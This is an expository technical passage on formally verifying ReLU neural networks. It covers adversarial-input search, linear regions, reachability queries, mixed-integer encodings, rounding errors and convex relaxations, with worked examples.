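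The researchers also used each method to make LeNet more robust. They computed an adversarial input for every training image, added these inputs to the training set and continued training at a reduced rate. The table shows results for the original network and for the networks after two rounds of this fine-tuning.

| LeNet | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS-B | Frequency by linear program | Severity by L-BFGS-B | Severity by linear program |
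|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned with L-BFGS-B | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned with the linear program | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

On the original network, the linear program found adversarial inputs for more than five times as many images as L-BFGS-B. A third method, which takes a single step of 20 units per pixel along the sign of the gradient, succeeded on only one of the 10,000 test images.

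One reviewer asked why finding more adversarial inputs should make an estimate less biased. Every adversarial input found is real, so by the inequality above each method gives a lower bound on the true frequency, and the higher of two lower bounds is closer to the true value. The comparison on the original LeNet is therefore sound even if most adversarial inputs lie outside the region.

Comparisons between different networks are less reliable. Fine-tuning with L-BFGS-B reduced the frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS-B, but hardly at all when measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to the kind of adversarial input it was trained on. The same reviewer pointed out that this criticism could also apply to Bastani and colleagues' method, because they used the linear program both to fine-tune a network and to measure the result.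 Fine-tuning also changes the linear regions. If the region around an image shrinks, the program may stop finding an adversarial input that still exists. The fall from 7.15% to 5.03% is in a lower bound, so it doesn't establish that the true frequency fell. L-BFGS-B is a partly independent check, and by that measure the frequency fell from 1.32% to 1.12%, a difference of 20 images out of 10,000.

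Later results suggest that the lower bound for LeNet may have been far from the true value. Croce and colleagues combined several searches on an ordinarily trained convolutional network for the same digits. Within a radius of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale (25.5 pixel units), they produced wrong labels for at least 74% of 1,000 test images. The figures are not directly comparable because the networks differ and the radius is somewhat larger. Bastani and colleagues also noted that LeNet was much more robust than most networks in earlier studies. Still, a measured frequency of 7.15% is not evidence that the other 92.85% of images are safe.

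For the CIFAR-10 network, the program found adversarial inputs for 61.5% of the images, at an average distance of only 2.82 pixel units, so the lower bound was high enough to be informative. One round of fine-tuning lowered the frequency to 59.6% and increased the average distance to 3.88, while accuracy fell from 91.31% to 90.35%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that substantial improvement would require new techniques.

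One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS noted that Bastani and colleagues had not verified their reproduction of the L-BFGS-B method and had left it out of the CIFAR-10 experiments. This reviewer also considered the networks outdated, the datasets very simple, and 15 seconds per image too slow for the much larger ImageNet collection. Another reviewer suggested choosing randomly between the alternatives for each ReLU, because always keeping the one that holds at x* biases the search.

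Another objection was that severity can get worse as a network becomes more robust, if the images that no longer have an adversarial input within ε are the ones whose adversarial inputs were relatively far away. This may have happened in the table, where fine-tuning with the linear program reduced the measured frequency but also lowered the average distance from 12.4 to 11.7. The reviewer proposed averaging over all images and counting those without an adversarial input within ε as zero, which equals the frequency multiplied by the severity. This measure is also flawed, because it is zero both for a perfectly robust network and for one whose adversarial inputs all lie at distance zero.

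### Do adversarial inputs lie in the same region?

Bastani and colleagues assumed that the linear behaviour of networks explains adversarial inputs. If so, an image and its adversarial counterpart might usually share a linear region, and searching only that region would lose little. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this premise directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*.

The ExactLine algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one affine piece of the network to the next. On a segment of the line where the network is affine up to a given layer, the input to each ReLU in that layer changes at a constant rate, so the algorithm can calculate exactly where it reaches zero. It splits the line at these points and repeats the calculation for the next layer. A line crosses far fewer regions than the full input space contains, and the algorithm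 often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from test images to adversarial inputs made with the gradient-sign method. The lines crossed many linear pieces, whereas the premise implies only one piece per line. They also crossed more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions did. In one set of measurements on normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

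The number of pieces would matter little if they all had nearly the same slopes. Comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece along the line, weighted by the piece's length, gave an average error above 250%. The affine map at the image therefore poorly described the network on the way to the adversarial input.

This result undermines the reason for expecting the nearest adversarial input to lie in the region of x*. Solutions are still valid, because any input the program returns must satisfy the region's inequalities. The result also does not show that the region has no adversarial inputs, because the gradient-sign method changes the pixels by a fixed amount and is not designed to stay in the region or find the nearest adversarial input. The program found solutions for 61.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, which shows that regions can contain very close adversarial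 inputs even in a deep network.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) draws almost the opposite conclusion from the geometry. It argues that two inputs closer together than the typical distance to a region border probably share a region, and are therefore unlikely to receive different labels. This applies to typical inputs, while an adversarial search looks for exceptional ones. Still, the argument suggests, as do newer measurements, that the distance to the border is a rough guide to robustness.

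The regions around the data also change during training. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the number of training images whose neighbourhood lies entirely in one linear region, where the program is conclusive, almost always grew as training progressed. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced an earlier finding that the density of regions near the data drops late in training while robustness to adversarial inputs rises. They also proved that this density limits how much the network's output can vary over the data. Sotoudeh and Thakur had also found that networks trained specifically for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines through the input space.

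Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) extended such measurements to more recent architectures in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They surround an input with a small frame of points, pass the frame through the network and count the units whose input is positive at some of the points and negative at others. In both image classifiers and language models, this count fell late in training as robustness increased. They attribute the fall to a few extremely large activations, which push the data away from the borders. In a small vision transformer, setting the four largest activations to zero raised the count from about 48 to 62, whereas setting four random ones to zero left it at about 47. Transformers also contain smooth operations, so the count does not strictly measure linear regions. But a conclusive answer from one region would require a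 count of zero, and this model's count was far higher even after the late fall.

### Whole pixel values and the final check

The linear program can return fractional pixel values, which a stored image cannot contain. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* likewise notes that its analysis assumes real-valued inputs and does not apply directly to images. Requiring whole numbers would make the program a different and generally much harder problem, so one normally rounds the solution afterwards.

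If x* and ε are whole numbers, rounding each pixel to the nearest whole number keeps the input within the distance limit, because the smallest and largest permitted values of every pixel are whole numbers too. Rounding may change the label, however, because two labels usually have equal scores at the solution.

Suppose score A in the small network is h₁ − 0.6 instead of h₁ − 1. The margin in the middle region is then x + 2.4, and the program returns x = −2.4, where the scores tie. Rounding gives x = −2, where the margin is 0.4 and the label is A again. If the program instead requires score B to exceed score A by α = 0.5, the solution is x = −2.9, which rounds to −3, where the margin is −0.6 and the label is B.

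The slopes of the margin, g₁, …, gₙ, determine how large α has to be. Rounding changes each pixel by at most 0.5, so within the region it changes the margin by at most 0.5·(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). An α of this size guarantees the label of the rounded image if that image is still in the region. But the sum can be large in an image with hundreds of pixels, and a larger α leads to a more distant solution or to none.

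Bastani and colleagues report that α = 3 eliminated the rounding problem for the linear program. For L-BFGS-B they used only 0.15, because larger values made the method find far fewer adversarial inputs. At that value, rounding made 8.3% of the adversarial inputs from the MNIST training set fail. They mention the required margin only when describing fine-tuning. If they measured the frequencies without it, the 7.15% for LeNet is a lower bound for real-valued inputs, and the figure for whole-number images could be somewhat lower than 7.15%.

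Running the real network on the finished image settles such doubts. A *witness* is a concrete input that proves that an adversarial input exists, and checking it takes one pass through the network and a comparison with x*. The image must be rounded, with every pixel in range and within ε of its original value, and the network must process it exactly as it would in use. The check also shows how the classifier breaks a tie. It exposes both errors in the formulas, such as the swapped equalities in the printed version of the program, and the small constraint violations that numerical solvers tolerate.

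The 54 linear programs in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* did not keep their solutions in the linear region, so a solution could fail on the real network. One program was meant to change the label of a photograph from "golden retriever" to "tiger cat", with the cat's score at least 0.1 higher. The real network instead gave the resulting image a score of 14.77 for "golden retriever" and only 2.27 for "tiger cat", so a single run was enough to reject it as an adversarial input. An answer of "infeasible" comes with no input to run, so a proof that no adversarial input exists has to deal with numerical error in another way.

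## The general question of reachability and its exact encoding

The linear program of Bastani and colleagues searches around one reference input, but many questions about a network concern a range of inputs, such as whether a controller ever steers towards an obstacle. Lomuscio and Maganti treat such questions as reachability problems. The term comes from software analysis, where the problem is to determine whether a program can get from certain starting states into a faulty state, such as one where two processes use a resource that only one may use at a time.

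### The reachability query

Let N be a network with m inputs and n outputs, I a set of inputs in ℝᵐ and O a set of outputs in ℝⁿ. Lomuscio and Maganti call O *reachable* from I if

there is an x in I with N(x) in O.

The set O usually describes outputs that should not occur. A yes answer then comes with a witness, which is an input in I that leads to such an output, and a no answer means that no such input exists.

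The definition allows any two sets, but Lomuscio and Maganti restrict their method to polyhedral ones, which they call "linearly definable". For example, bounding each input separately gives a polyhedral set, as does requiring the first output to exceed the second by at least 10. A union of two polyhedral sets is generally not polyhedral, but one can check each set separately, because O₁ ∪ O₂ is reachable exactly when O₁ or O₂ is. The same works for unions of input sets.

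Current verifiers accept queries in almost the same form. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification query as an input region and an output region. Linear constraints typically describe both regions. The verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) if any input in the first region has its output in the second, and UNSAT if none does.

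The field's annual competition also allows unions of polyhedral sets in one query, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that answered yes must supply an input, which the organisers check by running the network on it.

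The pair (I, O) cannot directly express a condition that links inputs to outputs. One benchmark in the competition tests whether a network's output stays close to a linear function of its input. Its designers added connections that carry the input to the output layer, so that O could constrain both. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query language that makes such workarounds unnecessary. A query can contain conditions on the inputs, outputs and hidden values of several networks, and it is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes them all true. For example, a query with two copies of the same network can test whether increasing an input ever lowers the output. The 2017 definition is the case of a single network with separate conditions on its inputs and outputs.

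### Computing whole sets of outputs or inputs

A reachability query asks only whether one suitable input exists. A more demanding task is to compute the set of all reachable outputs,

N(I) = {N(x) : x in I}.

Knowing N(I) is enough to answer the query for every O, because O is reachable exactly when it intersects N(I).

For a ReLU network N and a polyhedral set I, N(I) is a union of finitely many polyhedral sets. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) gives a method that computes this union layer by layer. Each layer's affine map takes a polyhedral set to another polyhedral set. The method then divides the result according to which entries are positive and sets the other entries to zero. A layer of n ReLUs can split each incoming set into up to 2ⁿ pieces, or 65,536 for n = 16, although many may be empty.

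*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes exact computation as often infeasible for high-dimensional inputs or very large networks. The alternative is to compute a larger set that contains the exact reachable set and is easier to compute. If O does not intersect this larger set, O is unreachable, but if they do intersect, O may or may not be reachable.

The backward question starts from the outputs and asks which inputs lead to O:

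{x in I : N(x) in O}.

*BernBRS* (2026) calls this the *backward reachable set*, and *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) calls it the *preimage*. For a ReLU network it is again a union of polyhedral sets. According to *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020), one can recover it from an exact forward computation by tracking which inputs produced each piece of N(I).

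The backward set shows how common inputs that lead to O are, while a yes-or-no query shows only whether any exist. Björklund and colleagues consider exact computation intractable in high dimensions, so they approximate the set from inside or outside. An inner approximation contains only inputs that lead to O, and an outer approximation contains all of them. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, they approximated the set of states in which the network pushes the cart left. Within ten minutes, their inner approximation covered about 90% of that set's volume, estimated by sampling.

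The forward and backward sets can both be described without listing every piece. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses *hybrid zonotopes*, which are sets defined by linear equations in continuous and binary variables. Each combination of binary values selects one convex piece. Lomuscio and Maganti use binary variables to express the two modes of a ReLU in the yes-or-no query.

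### Four inequalities for one ReLU

The exact constraint for a ReLU with input s and output z is the choice between z = s with s ≥ 0 and z = 0 with s ≤ 0. Lomuscio and Maganti express this choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and a constant M, which they describe only as "sufficiently large":

- z ≥ s
- z ≤ s + Mδ
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ M(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first two inequalities become z ≥ s and z ≤ s, so z = s. The third then requires s ≥ 0, so the ReLU is active, and the fourth requires z ≤ M.

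If δ = 1, the last two inequalities become z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, so z = 0. The first then requires s ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive, and the second requires s ≥ −M. (Many other authors use 1 for active and 0 for inactive.) When s = 0, both values of δ are allowed and both give z = 0.

Besides the intended conditions, each case leaves a limit involving M, and together these limits require s to lie between −M and M. If M is too small, the program excludes inputs that the real network accepts. It can then miss a witness and wrongly return no, but it cannot produce a false witness.

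If the input set is bounded, one can find a safe value of M by calculating bounds layer by layer. Suppose that a ReLU has weights wⱼ and bias b, and that each value it receives lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. Its input s is then at most

b + Σⱼ max(wⱼlⱼ, wⱼuⱼ),

and replacing max with min gives a lower bound. Applying the ReLU to both bounds gives the range of z for the next layer. The calculated ranges may be wider than the real ones, but this only makes M larger than necessary. If I is unbounded, the values inside the network may be unbounded too, and then no M covers every input.

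An extremely large M causes numerical errors because solvers accept values of δ slightly different from 0 or 1. If a solver treats δ = 0.00001 as zero and M is 1,000,000, the second inequality allows z to exceed s by 10.

### The equivalence theorem

The complete program combines the constraints that describe I, the affine equations and four ReLU inequalities for every hidden layer, and the constraints that describe O. An output layer without ReLUs needs only its affine equation. The objective is the constant 0. By Lomuscio and Maganti's theorem, O is reachable from I if and only if this program has a feasible solution.

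For the first direction, let x be an input in I with N(x) in O. Give every s and z the value that the network computes on x, and set δ = 0 for each ReLU with s ≥ 0 and δ = 1 for the others. All constraints then hold, provided that M ≥ |s| for every s. The published proof sketch omits this condition and the values of δ.

Conversely, the x in any feasible solution is a witness. It lies in I and determines every s in the first hidden layer, where the four inequalities force z = ReLU(s) whichever value δ has. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn, so the output variables equal N(x), and they satisfy the constraints that describe O. This half of the proof works for any M.

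By the theorem, the encoding is a *complete method*, meaning that the solver, given enough time, either finds a witness or proves that none exists. The method uses no reference input and does not fix any activation pattern in advance.

### A mixed-integer program, not a linear one

Lomuscio and Maganti call their encoding a "linear program" throughout, including in the theorem. Because δ can only be 0 or 1, the encoding is a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. They define MILP in their preliminaries and state that δ is binary, so the wording doesn't affect the mathematics. The name still matters for two reasons.

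The first is the time needed to solve the program. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, while mixed-integer programs are NP-hard in general. A reader who took the name "linear programming" literally would wrongly conclude that reachability for ReLU networks can be decided in polynomial time.

The other reason is that the theorem is false for a true linear program, in which δ could take any value from 0 to 1. Consider a ReLU with s = −1, so that its real output is 0, and let M = 6. With δ = ½, the four inequalities allow every z from 0 to 2, so a feasible solution could contain values that the network never computes. No other linear constraints would avoid this, because the graph of a ReLU is not convex.

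### The small network on [−3, 3]

The two-ReLU network from the first section, with h₁ = ReLU(x + 3), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and margin m = h₁ − 1 − 7·h₂, shows how the encoding works. Let I = [−3, 3]. Then x + 3 lies between 0 and 6, and x − 1 between −4 and 2, so M = 6 is large enough. To ask whether the margin can be −5 or less, one looks for numbers x, h₁ and h₂ and binary values δ₁ and δ₂ such that

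- −3 ≤ x ≤ 3;
- h₁ ≥ x + 3, h₁ ≤ x + 3 + 6δ₁, h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≤ 6(1 − δ₁);
- h₂ ≥ x − 1, h₂ ≤ x − 1 + 6δ₂, h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 6(1 − δ₂);
- h₁ − 1 − 7·h₂ ≤ −5.

The binary variables have four combinations. The table shows what the constraints allow in each case before the last line is added.

| δ₁ | δ₂ | Inputs allowed | Margin | Range of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | 9 − 6x | −9 to 3 |
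| 0 | 1 | −3 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + 2 | −1 to 3 |
| 1 | 1 | x = −3 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | none | – | – |

The reachable margins are therefore exactly those in [−9, 3]. No combination of δ₁ and δ₂ allows a margin of 3.5 or more. A margin of −5 or less is reachable, but only with δ₁ = δ₂ = 0. The margin is then 9 − 6x, so x must be at least 7/3. One witness is x = 2.5, where the ReLUs output 5.5 and 1.5, the scores are 4.5 and 10.5, and the margin is −6.

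All of these witnesses lie outside the linear region containing x = 0, which ends at x = 1. For inputs in I within that region, the margin never falls below −1. A linear program confined to the region would be infeasible for this query, even though the correct answer is yes.

Setting M too small would also give the wrong answer. With M = 5, an active h₁ could be at most 5, which would limit x to 2. The smallest margin would then be −3, so −5 would wrongly appear unreachable.

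The example also illustrates the two larger tasks. The set of reachable score pairs, N(I), consists of two line segments, one from (−1, 0) to (3, 0) and one from (3, 0) to (5, 14). Replacing it with the ranges of the individual scores, −1 to 5 for A and 0 to 14 for B, gives a much larger set that contains the pair (5, 0). The margin of that pair is 5, so the larger set could not rule out a margin of 3.5. The backward set for margins of −5 or less is the interval [7/3, 3], which is one ninth of I.

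### Four queries about a cart-pole controller

Lomuscio and Maganti tested the method on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It has three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and two outputs, which predict the future reward for pushing the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. The controller chooses the push with the higher predicted reward.

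Each specification requires the value for pushing right to exceed the value for pushing left by a minimum margin, either 100 or 10. The corresponding query is a search for a permitted state that violates this requirement. Positions run from −2.4 at the left end of the track to 2.4 at the right, and a negative angle means the pole leans right.

| | Position | Speed | Angle | Angular velocity | Required lead | Violating state |
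|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5° | 0 | 100 | none |
| 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −5° to −4° | −0.1 to 0.1 | 100 | none |
| 3 | −2 or less | −0.2 to 0.2 | −2° to −1.5° | −0.25 to 0.25 | 10 | none |
| 4 | −2 or less | −0.4 to 0.4 | −2° to 1° | 0 to 0.1 | 10 | found |

In the first two specifications, the pole leans right and the cart should move right to get back under it. The first concerns a single state, so running the network once would also have checked it. The second covers infinitely many states, so test runs could not have proved that all of them satisfy it. In the last two, the cart is close to the left end of the track and should return towards the middle.

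For the fourth query, the solver found a violating state in 0.04 seconds. The cart is at position −2.0 and moving left at speed 0.4, while the pole is almost upright, at −0.15°, with an angular velocity of 0.1. Lomuscio and Maganti conclude that the controller pushes in the wrong direction there. However, the query shows only that the value for pushing right does not exceed the value for pushing left by 10. If it were higher by 5, the controller would still push right. Running the network on the state would show which way it pushes. A query could search for wrong pushes directly by requiring the value for pushing left to be at least as high as the value for pushing right.

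All four queries concern a single decision, so even a perfect result would not prove that the pole stays up. Proving that would require following the controller and the physics of the cart over many steps. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, call this kind of problem closed-loop, and call a question about the network alone open-loop. Their cart-pole benchmark uses a different controller, which has to bring the cart and pole almost to rest at the centre within 8 seconds and keep them there for another 2 seconds.

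The verification tool CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only after its developers had reduced the range of starting values to 40% in each of the four dimensions, leaving about 2.6% of the original volume.

### Running times in 2017

Lomuscio and Maganti also measured how the method scales, using the commercial solver Gurobi on a desktop processor. They used the cart-pole controller, three other control networks, and two classifiers, one for Reuters news articles and one for the MNIST digits.

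| Network | Layer sizes | Binary variables | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | 31–42 | up to 0.04 |
| Mountain car | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 115–118 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Pendulum | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 41–48 | 0.02–0.65 |
| Acrobot | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 152–192 | 0.48–47.28 |
| Reuters | 1000, 512, 46 | 526 | 40.30 |
| MNIST | 4608, 128, 10 | 128 | 8.54 |

The control networks have more ReLUs than their queries have binary variables. The cart-pole network, for example, has 48 ReLUs, but its queries have at most 42 binary variables. This is probably because some ReLUs stay in the same mode for every permitted input and so need no δ. In the small network, h₁ needs no δ on [−3, 3] because x + 3 is never negative there, so h₁ = x + 3. A ReLU that is active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others is called *unstable*. Zhang and Xu likewise introduce a binary variable only when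 the calculated range of a ReLU's input includes both signs.

The number of binary variables does not determine the running time. The mountain-car queries had at least 115 binary variables and took at most 0.06 seconds. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing upwards, the hardest query had 192 binary variables and took 47 seconds, but another with 173 took only 3.3 seconds. Lomuscio and Maganti explain that the two slowest Acrobot queries required a full search of a large part of the state space.

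The results for the classifiers are weaker evidence. In both cases the researchers looked for an input they already knew existed, so the solver never had to prove that an output was unreachable. They also fixed all but 50 of the Reuters network's 1,000 inputs, and encoded only the last two layers of the MNIST network, leaving out its convolutional part.

These networks are small by later standards. The cart-pole controller has 658 weights and biases, while the 2025 competition included queries about an image classifier with 138 million. α,β-CROWN, which won that year, still used a mixed-integer encoding, but only for smaller networks.

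### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers. Solvers and networks both use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. A tiny discrepancy between two layers could make the program infeasible even though the real network produces the output in question. To prevent such false proofs of safety, Lomuscio and Maganti add a non-negative error term e for each neuron and weaken the first two inequalities:

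- z ≥ s − e
- z ≤ s + Mδ + e

The solver then minimises the sum of all error terms instead of the constant 0. A constraint limits this sum to 10⁻⁶, or to 10⁻⁴ for networks with binary inputs. The error terms enlarge the feasible set slightly, so a solution may no longer correspond exactly to a run of the network. Running the network on the solution's input shows whether that input is a real witness.

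The error terms make a negative answer more reliable, but they do not prove that it holds for the network as a computer runs it. Lomuscio and Maganti chose 10⁻⁶ because it is about ten times the machine epsilon of 32-bit numbers. Machine epsilon measures relative precision, but the absolute rounding error grows with the size of the number. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 4 × 10⁻⁶ apart. The first two cart-pole specifications require a difference of 100 between two outputs, so at least one output must have an absolute value of at least 50. Rounding that output alone can therefore cause an error above 10⁻⁶, the limit for the whole network. For these specifications, this would matter only if the difference came extremely close to 100.

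Many solvers still treat networks as functions of real numbers. Roy and colleagues therefore require whoever writes a query to choose the kind of arithmetic. Someone who declares the variables as "real" allows the solver to ignore floating-point effects and accepts that its answer may be wrong for the network in use. If the variables have a floating-point type such as "float32", the query is about the values the network actually computes.

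## Fixing, keeping or relaxing the binary variables

In Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding, each ReLU has a variable δ that is 0 if the ReLU is active and 1 if it is inactive. One can fix these variables in advance, keep them binary, or let them take any value between 0 and 1. Researchers have called all three resulting programs "linear programs", but their answers prove different things.

### One encoding, three programs

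The comparison is easier with a small change to the encoding. Instead of one large constant M, let each ReLU have its own lower bound l and upper bound u on its input s, calculated layer by layer for the permitted inputs. Only an unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, needs a δ, and its four inequalities become

- z ≥ s
- z ≤ s − lδ
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ u(1 − δ)

As before, δ = 0 forces z = s and δ = 1 forces z = 0. Gokavarapu proves that this version is exact whenever the bounds are valid.

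Let the permitted inputs be those within distance ε of the reference input x*, and let the program minimise the margin. An adversarial input exists exactly when the true minimum for some wrong label is zero or less. The δ variables can then be treated in three ways:

- *Fixing* each δ at its value for x* leaves only the linear region of x*. This is Bastani and colleagues' convex restriction, with the margin as the objective instead of the distance.
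- *Keeping* each δ in {0, 1} gives Lomuscio and Maganti's exact mixed-integer program.
- *Relaxing* each δ to the interval [0, 1] gives a true linear program again, the *convex relaxation*.

Every solution of the restriction is also a solution of the exact program, and every solution of the exact program is also a solution of the relaxation. A larger feasible set can only lower the minimum, so

minimum of the relaxation ≤ true minimum ≤ minimum of the restriction.

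The answers to the question "is there an adversarial input within ε?" therefore have different meanings.

| Program | δ | Minimum zero or less ("yes") | Minimum above zero ("no") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | fixed | proved, with a witness | proved for the region of x* only |
| Exact MILP | 0 or 1 | proved, with a witness | proved for every input within ε |
| Relaxation | 0 to 1 | undecided | proved for every input within ε |

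If the relaxation is feasible, its solution includes a concrete input x that may be a real adversarial input. Running the network on x shows whether the label changes. If the label stays the same, it remains unknown whether an adversarial input exists.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of robustness guarantees, defines a verification method as one that never certifies an input that has an adversarial input within ε. The exact program and the relaxation both meet this definition, but only the exact program is complete. The restriction is not a verification method, because it can find no adversarial input even when the neighbourhood contains one.

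### The triangle around one ReLU

The relaxation has a simple geometric form, which appears once δ is eliminated. The last of the four inequalities gives δ ≤ 1 − z/u. Since −l is positive, the second inequality then implies

z ≤ s − lδ ≤ s − l(1 − z/u) = s − l + lz/u.

Collecting the terms in z gives z(u − l)/u ≤ s − l, or

z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

Conversely, the relaxation allows any pair (s, z) that satisfies this inequality together with z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and l ≤ s ≤ u, because δ = 1 − z/u then satisfies all four original inequalities. The allowed pairs form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set containing the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Two of its edges make up the graph, and the third joins the graph's endpoints.

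The triangle is tallest at s = 0, where the real output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to −lu/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1 this is 0.5. Multiplying both bounds by ten also multiplies this maximum error by ten. The exact program gives the right answer with any valid bounds, but the relaxation's accuracy depends on how tight they are.

### Two networks with opposite results

For the two-ReLU network of the earlier sections, with margin h₁ − 1 − 7·h₂ and x* = 0, the restriction could not settle the case ε = 1.25. It covered inputs only up to x = 1. The relaxation covers the whole interval from −1.25 to 1.25. There, x + 3 is always positive, so h₁ = x + 3. The input x − 1 of the other ReLU lies between l = −2.25 and u = 0.25, so the triangle gives

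h₂ ≤ 0.25(x − 1 + 2.25)/2.5 = 0.1x + 0.125.

The margin is therefore at least x + 2 − 7(0.1x + 0.125) = 0.3x + 1.125. This bound is lowest at x = −1.25, where it equals 0.75. Since 0.75 is positive, no input within 1.25 of x* is adversarial.

The bound is exact here because a linear function on an interval has its minimum at an endpoint, and the upper edge of the triangle meets the ReLU at both endpoints. The same calculation proves robustness for every radius below 1.5, the true distance to the nearest adversarial input. It fails if the constant M = 6 replaces the individual bounds, because the upper edge becomes h₂ ≤ (x + 5)/2 and the relaxation's minimum falls to −18.625.

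A second network shows the opposite case. It has one input x, two ReLUs and the margin

m(x) = 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5).

Again let x* = 0, and let ε = 1. The margin is 0.6 for x ≤ −0.5, 0.1 − x for −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0, and 0.1 + x for x ≥ 0. Its minimum is 0.1, so no adversarial input exists at any distance from x*.

The relaxation cannot prove this. Let the outputs of the two ReLUs be z₁ and z₂. The input of the second ReLU lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the triangle relaxation allows z₂ to be as high as 0.75(x + 1). At the reference input, x = 0, it allows z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0.75, which gives a margin of 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15 and makes the reference input itself look adversarial. The real ReLU outputs only 0.5 there, so the real margin is 0.1.

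The restriction finds no adversarial input either. If it treats the ReLU with input zero as inactive, its region runs from −0.5 to 0, where the margin is at least 0.1. That leaves three quarters of the interval unexamined. Only the exact program determines whether the interval contains an adversarial input.

| Lowest margin | Relaxation | Exact MILP | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, ε = 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
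| First network, ε = 1.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| Second network, ε = 1 | −0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For a radius ε of at least 0.5, the relaxation's minimum on the second network is 0.35 − ε/2. The relaxation therefore proves robustness only for radii below 0.7, although the true distance is infinite. In general, the relaxation gives a lower bound on the pointwise robustness ρ, and the restriction gives an upper bound.

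The error arises because the relaxation lets each ReLU's output vary within its own triangle, even though both ReLUs receive the same x. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weakness to build difficult test cases. In its convolutional networks, the two ReLUs in each pair receive the same value plus different constants. The difference between their outputs is never negative, but a relaxation that treats them separately may allow negative values. Five leading verifiers each proved 31 to 36 of the 46 cases within ten minutes per case.

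### From the linear program to cheaper bounds

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses the triangle in a complete search that fixes the modes of some ReLUs and relaxes the rest. If the resulting linear program is infeasible, the search can discard every activation pattern that agrees with the fixed modes. The method also uses the linear program to tighten the bounds, minimising and maximising each neuron's value in turn. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, which can tighten the bounds further.

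Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks whose robustness is easy to prove, using the relaxation without a search. Training required a bound for every training image and every wrong label, and solving that many linear programs was impractical. They instead used the *dual*, a maximisation problem that accompanies every linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum, even if the solution is not optimal. Wong and Kolter computed such a solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. One of their digit classifiers had a proven error rate below 5.8% against all changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

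In the second example network, their shortcut amounts to replacing the two lower edges of the triangle with a single line parallel to the upper edge. For the ReLU with input x, this line is z₁ ≥ 0.5x. The margin is then at least

0.6 + 2(0.5x) − 0.75(x + 1) = 0.25x − 0.15,

with a minimum of −0.4 at x = −1. The full relaxation gave −0.15. But any line z₁ ≥ ax with a slope a between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound. With a = 0.375 the terms in x cancel, and the bound rises to −0.15. The verifier α,β-CROWN improves its bounds by adjusting such slopes with gradient ascent, which runs efficiently on graphics processors.

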